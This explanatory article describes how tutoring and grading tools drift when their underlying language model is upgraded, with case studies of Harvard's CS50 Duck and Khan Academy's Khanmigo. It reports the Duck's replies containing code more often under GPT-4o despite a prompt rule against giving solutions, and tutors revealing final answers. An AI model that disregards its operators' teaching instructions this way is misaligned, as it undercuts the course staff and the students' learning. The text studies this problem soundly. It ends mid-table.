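# Keeping educational AI tools stable when their underlying language model is upgraded

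## How a tutoring or grading tool depends on a model its makers do not control

An AI tutor, essay grader or writing coach is usually a fairly small program built around a large language model, a system that produces text in response to text. This *underlying model* produces nearly every word the student reads. Most schools and education companies rent the model instead of training their own. The *provider*, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it.

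Providers release new models every few months and switch off old ones. Moving a tool to a newer version, or to a different model, is an *upgrade*. An upgrade can change how the tool teaches even if its own code and instructions stay the same. A tutor may start giving answers it used to withhold, or a grader may mark the same essay lower. This is *behaviour drift*, a change in the output for the same input because the model, or the way the provider serves it, has changed. Some drift is welcome, but when a tool no longer does something it used to do acceptably, developers call it a *regression*. In early 2025, Liu, Zhao and colleagues on the staff of CS50, Harvard University's introductory computer science course, wrote in *Improving AI in CS50* that they wanted to ensure that new models "do not cause pedagogical regressions". A *pedagogical regression* is a loss of teaching quality, which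 can occur even in replies that contain no errors.

### One message, from the student and back

The CS50 Duck, the course's chatbot tutor, has a typical structure, which Liu and colleagues described as it stood in early 2025. When a student asks about a homework program, the question goes first to CS50.ai, a web server that the course team runs. The server adds a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a tool sends to the model with every request. CS50's prompts ran to nearly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and included an instruction not to give direct solutions to homework. The server also searches lecture captions for relevant passages and adds them to the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, which makes invented answers less likely. It then sends the request to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud service, and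 returns the model's reply to the student. Many tools check the reply before returning it, for instance by blocking long stretches of code or rejecting an essay score outside the marking scale.

The course team controls the application, the system prompt, the lecture material and any checks it adds, but not the model. In this case, OpenAI trained the model and Microsoft serves it on its own schedule. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that, besides the model, a closed system can include a hidden system prompt from the provider, filters, web search and unseen reasoning steps. An outsider who notices odd behaviour cannot reliably tell which part produced it.

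Some tools have another intermediary between them and the model's maker, such as a university. RWTH Aachen IT Center's *Default Model Update* (2026) announced on 19 March that GPT-4o would leave the German university's AI service on 31 March. Users who wanted to continue an existing chat had to move it to another model. The new default was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A lecturer there with an exercise built around GPT-4o would have had twelve days to test it on another model.

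The provider may also host the developer's own prompts and tests. OpenAI let developers store prompts on its platform and run tests on a hosted dashboard called Evals, but in June 2026 it announced that both services would close on 30 November. A team that kept its system prompt and test set there had to move them elsewhere, whether or not the model changed.

### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

A developer chooses a model by including its name in each request. A name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to a *snapshot*, a dated version that the provider says it will not change. The name gpt-4o is an *alias*, which the provider can point to a different version at any time. Requesting a snapshot instead of an alias is called *pinning*.

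Aliases behave differently, and their names don't show how, so a developer has to look up each one. Aliases that Google Cloud labels "auto-updated" always move to the newest stable Gemini model. OpenAI's gpt-4o alias was slower to move. In July 2026, a developer's list in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* still paired it with the August 2024 snapshot, although a November 2024 snapshot existed. Anthropic's undated name claude-opus-4-5 is just a second name for one dated model, and the company's *Model deprecations* gives both the same retirement date.

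Microsoft says that once a model is generally available on Azure, the weights (the numbers that training produced) and interface of that snapshot stay fixed, and security patches do not affect its output. Michaelov and colleagues are more sceptical about closed models in general, because hardware, software versions and numerical precision can all alter what a model produces, and providers rarely disclose them. Both positions can be right, but customers cannot check from outside and have to rely on the provider's word. A pinned snapshot is still steadier than an alias that moves between versions.

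The promise also has an end date. The providers' terms in the second half of 2026 differed a good deal:

| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens on the day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests to the model fail |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Standard deployments switch to a replacement, unless the developer has opted out, in which case they stop working |
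| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests to the model fail |
| Google Cloud | Varies by model, with published retirement dates | Auto-updated aliases have already moved on; requests to the retired model fail |

On 18 September 2026, Google restricted its older Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, and said it would keep serving the models "until further notice".

Microsoft can upgrade a model on Azure without any action by the developer. Each standard deployment is set to upgrade as soon as a new default version appears, to upgrade only when its current version retires, or never to upgrade. Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' notice before it changes a default, and warns that they may notice changes in behaviour. A deployment set never to upgrade stops working when its version retires, and Microsoft grants no extensions. On 31 March 2026, the day GPT-4o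 left the Aachen service, Microsoft moved Azure's standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1. It had not previously offered GPT-5.1 in that regional type of deployment. Customers could normally test a replacement about 90 days ahead in a global deployment, but a school that had to keep its data in one region might have been unable to use real student work in those tests.

Pinning a tool to a model snapshot postpones an upgrade and lets the developer choose when to make it, but only until the provider shuts the snapshot down. For example, OpenAI will shut down both the alias gpt-5 and the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026. A tool pinned to that snapshot from the start will have had about sixteen months of stability before it has to change models near the end of an autumn term. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended gpt-5.6-sol as the replacement, but by mid-November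 it recommended gpt-6.1-sol, so a team that had tested the suggested replacement over the summer had tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended.

The notice periods for retiring models are not very stable either. An August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, but the minimum is now 60 days. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. That gave users exactly 60 days, well short of a semester. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, half of what its policy sets for generally available models. In thread titles on the OpenAI Developer Community forum, users complained of a shutdown "without required notice" and asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a "Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

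Switching to a different host does not reliably give a tool's makers more time with a model. Under the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, Azure would keep GPT-5 until February 2027, two months longer than OpenAI, but would drop GPT-4.1 in October 2026, three months sooner than OpenAI. The same schedule kept several newer models, including GPT-5.4, available for about twelve months instead of eighteen.

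Teachers who build a tutor inside ChatGPT, as a "custom GPT", face a different retirement schedule from developers who call the model from their own software. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, but those developers saw no change at that point. OpenAI said business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April.

### Why a more capable model can give worse feedback

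Forced upgrades matter partly because new models are not always better at everything. They usually score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but Microsoft still lists "New model performs worse than the current model" as a common issue in its upgrade guide, and suggests comparing scores, adjusting the model's instructions or trying a different model.

Much of the reason is how models are trained. A language model first learns to predict text. Its maker then trains it further on examples and ratings of good replies, which shapes how much help it offers, how long and how warm its answers are, and how literally it follows instructions. These habits differ somewhat with each new model. They also suit a general audience, which mostly wants its questions answered. Liu and colleagues observed that tools like ChatGPT, which are trained to be helpful in conversation, focus on immediate assistance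 and so hinder longer-term understanding. Greater ability can make this worse, because a stronger model finds and fixes a bug that a weaker one might have had to ask the student about.

The system prompt is the other part of the explanation. Developers mostly write one by trial and error. They run some questions, add a sentence to prevent each bad reply they find, and stop when the replies look right. The finished prompt therefore corrects only the faults of the model it was tested on. In a comment quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Ted Sanders of OpenAI called it impossible to prevent every regression, "especially if those prompts were originally tuned to the quirks of the older model" (Willison, 2025).

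One well-documented change between models is how literally they follow prompts. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 warned developers that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred". *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) quotes this warning in its account of how Tursio, a business search company, had to rewrite its prompts. Teaching prompts are full of implicit rules. Any experienced teacher asked to "help the student debug" would understand that the student should do most of the debugging.

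The difference can be small, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the system prompt contains the line "Do not write the student's program for them." A beginner has written a Python function to find the largest number in a list. It starts with `largest = 0`, loops through the list, and replaces `largest` whenever a number is bigger. The student reports that the function returns 0 for the list −3, −7, −2 and asks why.

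The old model replies, "Try following the loop by hand with that list. What is in `largest` before the loop starts, and is any number in the list greater than it?" The new model replies, "No negative number is greater than 0, so `largest` never changes. Replace `largest = 0` with `largest = numbers[0]` and it will work."

Both replies are correct, but the new one leaves the student nothing to do except copy the corrected line. With the old reply, the student still has to trace the loop, notice the problem with the starting value and think of a better one. The new reply is arguably better technical support because it is complete and quick to use. It also complies with a literal reading of the system prompt, since a single corrected line is not a program. Both replies would pass an accuracy check, so a developer who tests only for accuracy would miss the regression.

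Tone can shift unnoticed in the same way. When OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that dealt with tone, relevance and conversational flow, it said such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". Users still notice them. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then brought it back, partly because some subscribers preferred its manner. In a grading tool, the equivalent trait is *severity*, the tendency to score lower or higher than a reference on the same work. A model that applies each line of a marking scheme to the letter may well grade more harshly than one that reads the scheme generously, even though neither has misread the essay.

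### Four causes of changed output, and the noise around them

When a teacher reports that the tutor has got worse, a new model is only one possible explanation.

The most obvious way a tool's underlying model changes is by replacement, whether the developer chose the upgrade or an automatic setting carried it out. The provider may also alter the model, or the service around it, while keeping the same name. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and its developer service to change the style of its responses. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Microsoft's model router, which picks a model for each request, had changed its pool of models with no new version number. The cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis told InfoQ that API stability and behavioral stability are different. Software rarely detects either kind of change, because the replies still arrive in the expected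 format.

Developers also change their own tools by rewording the system prompt, loading new lecture material or loosening a filter. Any of these changes can affect the replies as much as a new model can. For this reason, Liu and colleagues wanted to test their own prompt edits as well as OpenAI's updates. If a team switches models and rewrites the prompt in the same week, nobody can tell afterwards how much of the effect came from each change.

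The way students use a tutor also changes during a course. In the first week they ask what a loop is, and on the night before a deadline they paste in forty lines and ask for a fix. They learn which phrasings get code out of the tutor and pass them on. The share of replies that contain code will then rise even if the model, prompt and filters stay the same. On a dashboard of weekly averages, this rise looks just like behaviour drift, although only the inputs have changed.

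Random variation lies behind all four. A language model normally picks each next word partly by chance, so an unchanged model can answer the same question with a hint one day and a full solution the next. Developers used to reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, but Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its service dated 21 October 2026. Michaelov and colleagues note that even where such controls exist, closed models do not offer fully deterministic output.

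The noise is large enough to matter for small tests. Take the rates that Liu and colleagues counted, code blocks in 20 per cent of GPT-4's messages and 25 per cent of GPT-4o's, and suppose a developer tries to detect such a rise with 50 questions and one reply per question from each model. If the replies are independent, the standard error of the difference, its typical size from chance alone, is

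√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8 percentage points, which is more than the 5-point rise itself. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer would need about 1,100 replies from each model. A cheap precaution is to run the old model twice on the same questions first. Whatever difference appears between those two runs is noise, and the new model has to differ by more than that before anyone blames the upgrade.

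Developers can tell the causes apart in several ways. *Offline evaluation* means running a fixed set of test inputs through a model before students see it. Because the questions and prompt stay the same, any difference larger than random variation must come from the model or how it is served. For graders, the fixed set is often an *anchor set*, a collection of student work, usually with human scores, that the developer re-scores with each version to check whether grading has become stricter or more lenient. A *canary* is one or a few fixed inputs that the developer sends every day to catch changes the provider makes without changing the model's name. None of these methods shows how real students will respond to the new replies or what they will ask next. To find out, developers run a *live experiment*, randomly assigning real conversations or users to two versions over the same period so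 that deadlines and new assignments affect both groups equally.

All of these produce more text than teachers can read, so many teams use an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates the output of another model or of a student, for part of the rating. CS50 had GPT-4 compare pairs of tutor replies, starting from the question "Which response is from the better tutor?" Teams need to check the judge against human raters, as Liu and colleagues did with their teaching staff. The judge also has its own version name and retirement date, and a team that upgrades it together with the tutor can't tell which upgrade changed the ratings.

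## The CS50 Duck after its move from GPT-4 to GPT-4o

CS50's staff found in their message logs that the CS50 Duck's replies contained code more often after it moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4o, although it was instructed not to give solutions. The change probably made the tutor worse at teaching. Liu and colleagues published the counts and described their attempts to make the tutor teach more like the course's best human staff.

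About 70 students tried the Duck in summer 2023. By mid-November 2024, roughly 211,000 had used it, most of them through the free online version of the course. It had handled 10 million queries by then, at an average cost of $1.50 per student per year.

The CS50 Duck's name comes from rubber-duck debugging, in which a programmer finds a mistake by explaining the code aloud to a toy duck. In *CS50 Educator Workshop*, Malan, Liu and Zhao (2025) showed teachers part of the duck's system prompt. The prompt describes the model as a friendly teaching assistant and a rubber duck, and includes the line "Do not provide full answers to problem sets".

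*Teaching CS50 with AI*, by Liu, Zenke and colleagues, describes the 2023 design. The course's server adds the system prompt, strips out personal details, wraps the student's question in fixed instructions and sends the model the whole conversation so far. Students start with ten "hearts", use one for each question and get one back every three minutes. The limit saves money and encourages students to stop and think.

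The server also used OpenAI's models for tasks that students never saw. If a message contained odd strings of symbols, the server sent GPT-4 a separate request asking whether the student was trying to trick the tutor, and ended the session if the answer was yes. Replacing GPT-4 could therefore change which students got cut off, as well as how the Duck taught. The server used another OpenAI model to match questions from the course's discussion forum to 30-second segments of lecture captions.

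### A quarter more code

Liu and colleagues searched about 10 million logged messages for code blocks, the separate panels in which a chatbot sets out program code.

| What the team counted | Under GPT-4 | Under GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 6,487,201 | 3,203,702 |
| Replies with a code block | 1,326,273 | 817,739 |
| Share of replies with a code block | 20% | 25% |
| Share of conversations with a code block | 44% | 56% |

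When the CS50 Duck moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the share of its replies that contained code rose from 20.4 to 25.5 per cent, a relative increase of about a quarter. Under GPT-4o, more than half of all conversations included code.

Chance cannot explain a rise of 5 percentage points across millions of replies. If the replies were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03 points. Replies within a conversation tend to resemble each other, so the actual error is larger, but even if the logs carried only a hundredth of the information their size suggests, it would be about 0.3 points.

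The team also counted stock phrases. Variants of "here's an example" appeared 1.9 million times, and "here's how you can" 210,000 times. The Duck often gave a full answer when it promised a basic example, and a detailed list of next steps when it promised a hint. The counts combine both models, so they reflect a long-standing fault and don't measure the effect of the upgrade.

### Instruction dilution

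Liu and colleagues call the underlying problem "instruction dilution", in which a model given a long, detailed system prompt fails to follow some of its rules. The Duck's prompt had to cover its manner, its permitted topics, academic honesty and corrections to outdated answers, so the rule against giving out solutions was one of many.

Dilution reasonably explains why GPT-4 was already putting code in a fifth of its replies, but it explains the rise under GPT-4o less well. If the prompt stayed the same length, dilution would produce more code only if GPT-4o handled long prompts worse than GPT-4 did. GPT-4o may instead have been more likely to write code at any prompt length. The team would have had to vary the prompt length on a single model to separate these explanations, and they reported no such test.

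A team that blames dilution will shorten its prompt, but this may do little if the new model's default behavior is the cause.

### How much of the rise came from the model

Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to the change of model, and they may well be right. But their evidence is a before-and-after count, so anything else that changed between the two periods could also have contributed.

The paper does not give the date of the switch. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the GPT-4 figures probably cover most of a year or longer, including a complete autumn course on campus. The GPT-4o figures cover about six months at most. The two periods therefore probably differ in their mix of campus and online students, and in how far those students had got in the course.

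The published figures suggest that how often replies contained code depended a good deal on the type of conversation. The 1.3 million conversations averaged about seven replies each. If GPT-4 had scattered its code blocks at random, about 80 per cent of its conversations would have contained at least one, but only 44 per cent did. Code was concentrated in certain conversations, presumably those where students wanted help writing or fixing a program. More conversations of that kind would raise the overall rate of code blocks under any model.

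Some invented figures show how large the shift would have to be. Suppose a model puts code in 40 per cent of its replies to requests for help with a program, and in 10 per cent of its replies to everything else. If a third of all questions are requests for help with a program, the overall rate is

(1/3 × 40%) + (2/3 × 10%) = 20%.

If such requests grow to half of all questions, the rate reaches 25 per cent with no change in the model. An increase from a third to a half is large for a tool with so many users, which is one reason to think the model contributed to the rise. A smaller increase in such requests could still explain some of it.

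The application may have changed too. At first, the server looked up lecture captions only for forum questions, but the later description of the Duck mentions no such limit. The staff had also revised their prompts many times, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether the system prompt stayed the same around the time of the switch.

A code block is also only a rough sign that the tutor has given away an answer. A general three-line example of a loop counts as a code block, and so does the student's own faulty line quoted back. A reply such as "Replace `largest = 0` with `largest = numbers[0]`" gives away the fix without a code block. The prompt's line about "full answers" doesn't rule out code. If GPT-4o tended to put code in a separate block where GPT-4 had written it within a sentence, the count would rise even if students got no more help. Human readers could check this by judging a sample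 of replies from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

Two later deployments show how hard it is to isolate one cause. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared two tutors on the same ten problems. An introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, used one in autumn 2024 and the other in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the 2025 prompt first made the model look for likely misconceptions in a list that instructors had written. According to an LLM judge, the share of replies that revealed the answer fell from about 6 per cent to 0.35 per cent.

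That fall is about as large, in percentage points, as the rise at CS50, and it happened without a new model. A prompt edit could therefore plausibly have moved CS50's count by several points, though the two measures differ. The fall at Berkeley can't be attributed entirely to the new prompt either, because the two tutors had different students. Niousha and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to assign tutors at random within a single semester.

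They also found that judging a tutor by its students' next attempt can be misleading. When the 2024 tutor revealed the answer, students correctly applied 68 per cent of the suggestions they acted on, compared with 51 per cent when it did not. For the 2025 tutor, the figures were 79 and 53 per cent. The researchers suspect that students were copying the answer. An upgrade that made a tutor reveal more answers would look like an improvement on this measure.

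*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) studied automated feedback in a web development course at Aalto University in Finland. The course used o3-mini in autumn 2025, GPT-5-mini in spring 2026 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026. Students who received a broad diagnosis of their errors solved exercises faster than students without AI feedback in autumn, but more slowly in spring. Nearly everything else changed along with the model, so this difference is not enough to conclude that GPT-5-mini wrote worse diagnoses.

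However, the system had assigned feedback at random for much of the first period, whereas later students had to opt in. The prompts, the model settings, parts of the ordinary automatic grading and most of the students had also changed. Mihaylova and colleagues therefore do not attribute differences between the periods to the model alone. They could more reliably compare the broad diagnosis with a hint about a single problem, because the system used both formats in all three periods.

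CS50 would face the same difficulty if it compared its autumn 2026 logs with the previous year's. The Harvard Crimson's *‘Night and Day’* (2026) reported that the course had a new lecturer and two shorter lectures a week instead of one long one. One student said the problem sets were harder than the material in the lectures. Any of this could change what students ask the Duck.

The team could have used the 2024 logs to check whether the share of replies with code jumped on the day of the switch and stayed high. A gradual change in the students would not explain such a jump well. Better still, the team could have run an offline evaluation, sending a few thousand old questions to both models with the same system prompt. Randomly assigning live conversations to the two models, as Khan Academy does, would also have shown how students responded. Judging by the published figures, the switch probably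 did increase the amount of code, but the size of the increase is unknown.

### Teaching fellows choose between replies

Before this work, the course had no systematic way to measure how well the Duck taught. Its teaching fellows (Harvard's term for teaching assistants) had noticed that the Duck gave too much help, but reading replies one at a time took too long. The team built a platform for *paired comparison*, in which a fellow sees two replies to the same question and picks the one that teaches better or says there is no real difference. With this method, the staff don't have to agree on what a score of seven out of ten means.

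In summer 2024, 29 fellows compared pairs of replies to 50 questions that students had asked over the previous year. One reply in each pair came from the Duck's existing system prompt. The other came from a revised prompt that told the model to encourage students and ask leading questions, rather than diagnose errors or supply next steps. The fellows made 1,309 comparisons in total, and 24 of the fellows completed all 50. Eighteen had taught for at least two semesters, so they had worked on the course before the Duck existed.

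| Type of question | Number of questions | All fellows: existing / revised / no difference | Experienced fellows: existing / revised / no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 15 | 41% / 54% / 5% | 38% / 58% / 4% |
| Debugging | 15 | 53% / 46% / 2% | 46% / 52% / 3% |
| Error messages | 10 | 46% / 47% / 7% | 40% / 53% / 7% |
| Introductory coding | 5 | 33% / 46% / 21% | 35% / 45% / 19% |
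| Concepts | 5 | 26% / 27% / 46% | 29% / 30% / 41% |

The fellows chose the revised prompt about 47 per cent of the time and the existing one about 43 per cent, weighted by the number of questions. In comments explaining their choices, some thought that students would stop thinking once they saw code. Others found the existing prompt kinder to a student under stress, or thought that the revised one offered too little to get started. On debugging questions, the experienced fellows preferred the revised prompt, but the group as a whole preferred the existing one.

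This disagreement makes it harder to say what counts as a pedagogical regression. If good teachers split almost evenly over how much help to give, a new model that gives more help will seem worse to some and better to others. A course has to decide what it wants from its tutor before it can say that an upgrade made the tutor worse. CS50 had decided, at least in principle, that the Duck should put long-term learning ahead of quick help.

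The trial compared two prompts. The platform could also have compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o using the same prompt, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison. The fellows saw only the first reply to each question, and one refused to choose the revised prompt because it was impossible to know what help would follow the student's next message.

The team then ran an LLM judge, GPT-4, ten times on the same 50 pairs and took its most frequent choice for each question. It chose the revised prompt for 25.5 questions, the existing one for 15 and neither for 9.5, with the halves coming from ties between runs. The judge was fairly consistent, making the same choice in at least eight runs for 44 of the 50 questions. This doesn't show that its choices were right, because a biased judge can make the same mistake in every run.

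Liu and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human choices on 41 of 50 questions, or 82 per cent. They counted agreement if the judge's choice matched the development team's choice, the most popular choice among all fellows, or the most popular choice among experienced fellows. This definition was generous, because more than one choice counted as correct whenever those three differed. With only 50 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 90 per cent. This is good enough for using the judge to pick out replies for staff to read from a large set, but it is weak evidence for letting the judge approve a new model on its own. Any replacement for the judge would need the same check against human choices.

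### Four examples and fifty conversations

The near-draw convinced the team that rules in a system prompt were not enough, so they added four sample exchanges to the revised prompt to show the model how to teach. This technique, called *few-shot prompting*, is meant to make the model continue in the style of the examples.

*Fine-tuning* adjusts a model's weights to make replies like those in a developer's sample conversations more likely. CS50's staff prepared 50 conversations, seven of them with several exchanges, and the training program went through the set five times. In the samples, the tutor tactfully refuses to write a student's code, guides students towards finding their own bugs, and answers general questions about concepts directly. Liu and colleagues found it hard to fit such distinctions into a single system prompt.

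In autumn 2024, 72 fellows from Harvard and Yale compared the original prompt, the version with four examples and the fine-tuned version. This time they played the student in whole conversations with two versions, then chose between them. The team had tried using a language model as the student, but its questions were not realistic enough. In 480 comparisons, the fellows preferred each new version to the original about 60 per cent of the time.

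The team also turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. A 60 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, since

400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 70,

which in chess would be a modest advantage. The original rated clearly below both new versions, but the fine-tuned version's small lead over the one with four examples was within the margin of error. If the 480 comparisons were spread evenly over the three possible pairs, each pair had about 160, and a 60 per cent win rate has a margin of roughly 8 points either way. The fellows still preferred the original in a substantial minority of cases. Some found the fine-tuned version wordy and, now and then, too eager to provide complete answers.

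Both new versions also included the revised prompt's instructions, and the team did not test the revised prompt without examples in this round, so some of the improvement may have come from those instructions rather than from the examples or the training. The version with four examples had a longer prompt than the original and still did better, which is weak evidence against the simplest form of instruction dilution. A prompt's content may matter more than its length, although Liu and colleagues warn that adding many more examples could make dilution worse.

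The experiment showed a real improvement, but only on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than the GPT-4o that the Duck ran on. OpenAI offered fine-tuning only for GPT-4o-mini at the time, so the team ran all three versions on it to keep the comparison fair. Liu and colleagues did not test whether any version kept its style on a newer model, and they did not report how many code blocks the new versions produced. The results therefore don't show whether either method would have prevented the rise in code blocks that prompted the work.

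The team could have tested whether the examples made the tutor more stable as well as better by running the original prompt and the version with four examples on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using the same questions. If the examples added stability, replies would have changed less between the models when the examples were present.

The two methods would also need different work at the next upgrade. A team can send its four examples to any new model in minutes, but they make every request longer, and the team has to check that the new model imitates them as well as the old one did. A fine-tune exists only in the weights of the model the team trained. When the provider retires that model, the team has to fine-tune a new one from scratch, if the provider allows it. The 50 sample conversations will probably stay useful the longest, because staff can use them to train or test later models.

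### What CS50 has published since

At its 2025 workshop for teachers, CS50 reported totals of 317,000 users and 15 million prompts for the Duck. The slides repeated the original code-block counts and the results of the same two trials, and included no newer evaluation. CS50 then promised high-school teachers an "even-better" Duck for 2025–26 without saying what had improved. In February 2026, Liu, Malan and colleagues were still teaching educators to build chatbots with OpenAI's GPT models (*Teaching with AI*, 2026).

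CS50's documentation does not name the Duck's model and lists only the studies from 2024 and 2025. A Harvard University site's list of talks and papers by David Malan, the course's long-time instructor, runs to September 2026 but includes no later study of the Duck across a change of model. The Duck may well have changed models since those studies. If it was still using a standard Azure deployment of one of the two GPT-4o snapshots that Microsoft replaced on 31 March 2026, it moved to GPT-5.1 mid-semester unless the team had turned off automatic upgrades.

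The staff have added a safeguard that does not depend on the model following its prompt. Malan told Larkin (2026), in *Taming the Duck, for starters*, that instructions alone tend "not to be sufficient". The course's code now evaluates each reply before the student sees it, and sometimes rejects it or asks the model to try again. The team can keep this check when the model changes, but a new model that breaks the rules more often will cause more retries and slower answers. If the check uses a language model, it may drift as well. Recording the number of rejected replies would also be useful, because a sudden rise after an upgrade could alert staff within a day or so, much sooner than counting code blocks in 10 million messages.

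## How Khan Academy tests model changes on live tutoring conversations

Khan Academy avoids the main weakness of CS50's before-and-after counts by running the old and new models at the same time. The American nonprofit, known for its free lessons and exercises, launched its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. When it considers another model for Khanmigo, it runs an experiment on a share of real conversations. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and reports the results of three such tests.

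Students mostly use Khanmigo in two places. In Exercise, they work through a set of practice questions, typically four or seven, and can ask the tutor about the one on the screen. In Tutor Me, they bring a problem from elsewhere, such as a homework sheet.

### One line to change the model

Khanmigo takes several steps to write a reply. In Exercise, the software screens the student's message for unsuitable content and passes it to a separate Math Agent, which looks for mathematical mistakes. The main model then gets the agent's findings and writes the reply. Each step can use a different model.

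Khan Academy's engineers built each step as an "AI Component", a function that usually calls a language model. Every component runs through a single entry point, which logs the component's activity and accepts *overrides*, lines in a settings file that each replace one of the component's inputs. For example, the line `LLMClassifier.model: openai/gpt-4.1` switches a classifier to GPT-4.1. Other overrides can swap a prompt or remove a step.

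The same line works in offline evaluations and live experiments, so students get the configuration that the developers tested. For an offline test, the developer lists the test cases, the versions to compare and the checks to apply, and the software runs every case through every version. For a live experiment, a program called GrowthBook assigns each conversation a version. Developers can also change the model without changing anything else.

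This design makes it easy to replace a model and just as easy to switch back. The experiments test whether the new model teaches as well as the old one.

### Checking mathematics by running code

In September 2022, Khan Academy's staff tried out an early version of GPT-4 by typing prompts into Slack, a workplace chat program. The model gave one of them the answer 9 + 5 = 15, according to Stirrup's (2026) report on a talk by Kelli Hill, Khan Academy's head of data. DiCerbo explains in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* that a language model predicts the most probable next number, which is not always the right one. Khan Academy therefore gave Khanmigo a calculator, but Khanmigo sometimes misjudged a student's work even when its own calculation was correct, according to Khan Academy's *Why We’re Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring*.

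The Math Agent addresses both problems. It uses a language model but can also run the student's mathematics as Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. The sandbox includes NumPy, a library for numerical work, and SymPy, a library for algebra. Suppose a student expands 3(*x* + 4) and gets 3*x* + 4. SymPy can expand the expression to 3*x* + 12, and the agent can report to the tutor that the student forgot to multiply the 4 by 3. SymPy will return 3*x* + 12 whichever language model the tool uses, so an upgrade cannot change that part of the feedback.

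The protection is partial because a language model still determines what to calculate. If it misinterprets the student's message, SymPy will correctly expand the wrong expression. The main tutor can also fail to use the result or misstate it.

Khan Academy's experience suggests the check is worth having. Stirrup reports that math errors doubled when Khan Academy removed the Math Agent to speed up replies, so it put the agent back. It also tried GPT-5, which replied faster but was less accurate at math, and reversed that change too. Stirrup gave no error rates and wrote for the company behind GrowthBook, which has an interest in success stories about testing. Still, the GPT-5 trial is a clear example of a newer model doing worse at something a tutor needs.

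Running the agent takes time on every message. When developers told it to aim for under 50 words, the median wait for a complete reply fell by 32.7 per cent. The agent had also been sending the tutor long-winded guidance on how to respond. After the developers limited it mainly to checking the student's steps, the tutor gave away the final answer 85.5 per cent less often. Udeshi and colleagues believe the guidance had diluted the main system prompt, and CS50's staff suspected a similar problem with their own long prompt. A checking step is probably safest when it passes on a short verdict and leaves the teaching to the tutor.

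Khan Academy's blog reports a 50 per cent reduction for what appears to be the same experiment. The paper's 85.5 per cent is the better figure to use because the paper gives a margin of error (±5.56 points) and describes the measure.

### What the experiments measure

The main measure in Exercise is *next-item correctness*, which is how often a student who has used Khanmigo gets the next question right. It counts only questions that the student attempts without Khanmigo's help, because a tutor can raise scores during practice without teaching anything. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it.

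Khan Academy's platform marks the answers itself, so next-item correctness doesn't depend on an LLM judge. The measure leaves out students who ask for help again on the next question, and a new model may change which students those are. If a stricter tutor leads more of the weaker students to ask for help again, they drop out of the count and the score rises without any extra learning. The excluded group could be large, since Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations* that students used the tutor on the next question after more than 60 per cent of longer conversations.

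The main measure in Tutor Me is *cognitive engagement*, or how much of the thinking the student does. Students are passive if they type "idk" or try to get the tutor to give them the answer, active if they carry out the tutor's steps, and constructive if they explain their reasoning or ask a targeted question. Two experts labelled about a hundred conversations and refined the definitions until they agreed. Weatherholtz and colleagues then turned the definitions into a prompt for an LLM judge, which ran on a dated GPT-4o snapshot. The judge agreed with one of the experts on 87 to 94 per cent of 344 conversations, depending on the category, about as often as the experts had agreed with each other.

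In six US school districts, the judge labelled 72 per cent of conversations passive and fewer than 1 per cent constructive. Students were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after an active conversation than after a passive one. The researchers compared students with themselves, so fixed differences in ability can't explain the gap. But students may both engage more and answer better on a good day, so a model that gets them to engage more won't necessarily teach them more.

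Khan Academy also tracks how often the tutor gives away the final answer before the student submits one, the share of conversations with a math error, the waiting time, the number of turns and the reading level of the replies. It will accept a small loss on these to improve a main measure. LLM judges supply three of the figures, and Udeshi and colleagues publish how often each judge is wrong:

| What the judge looks for | Share of clean cases it wrongly flags | Share of real cases it misses |
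|---|---|---|
| Cognitively engaged students | 8% | 17% |
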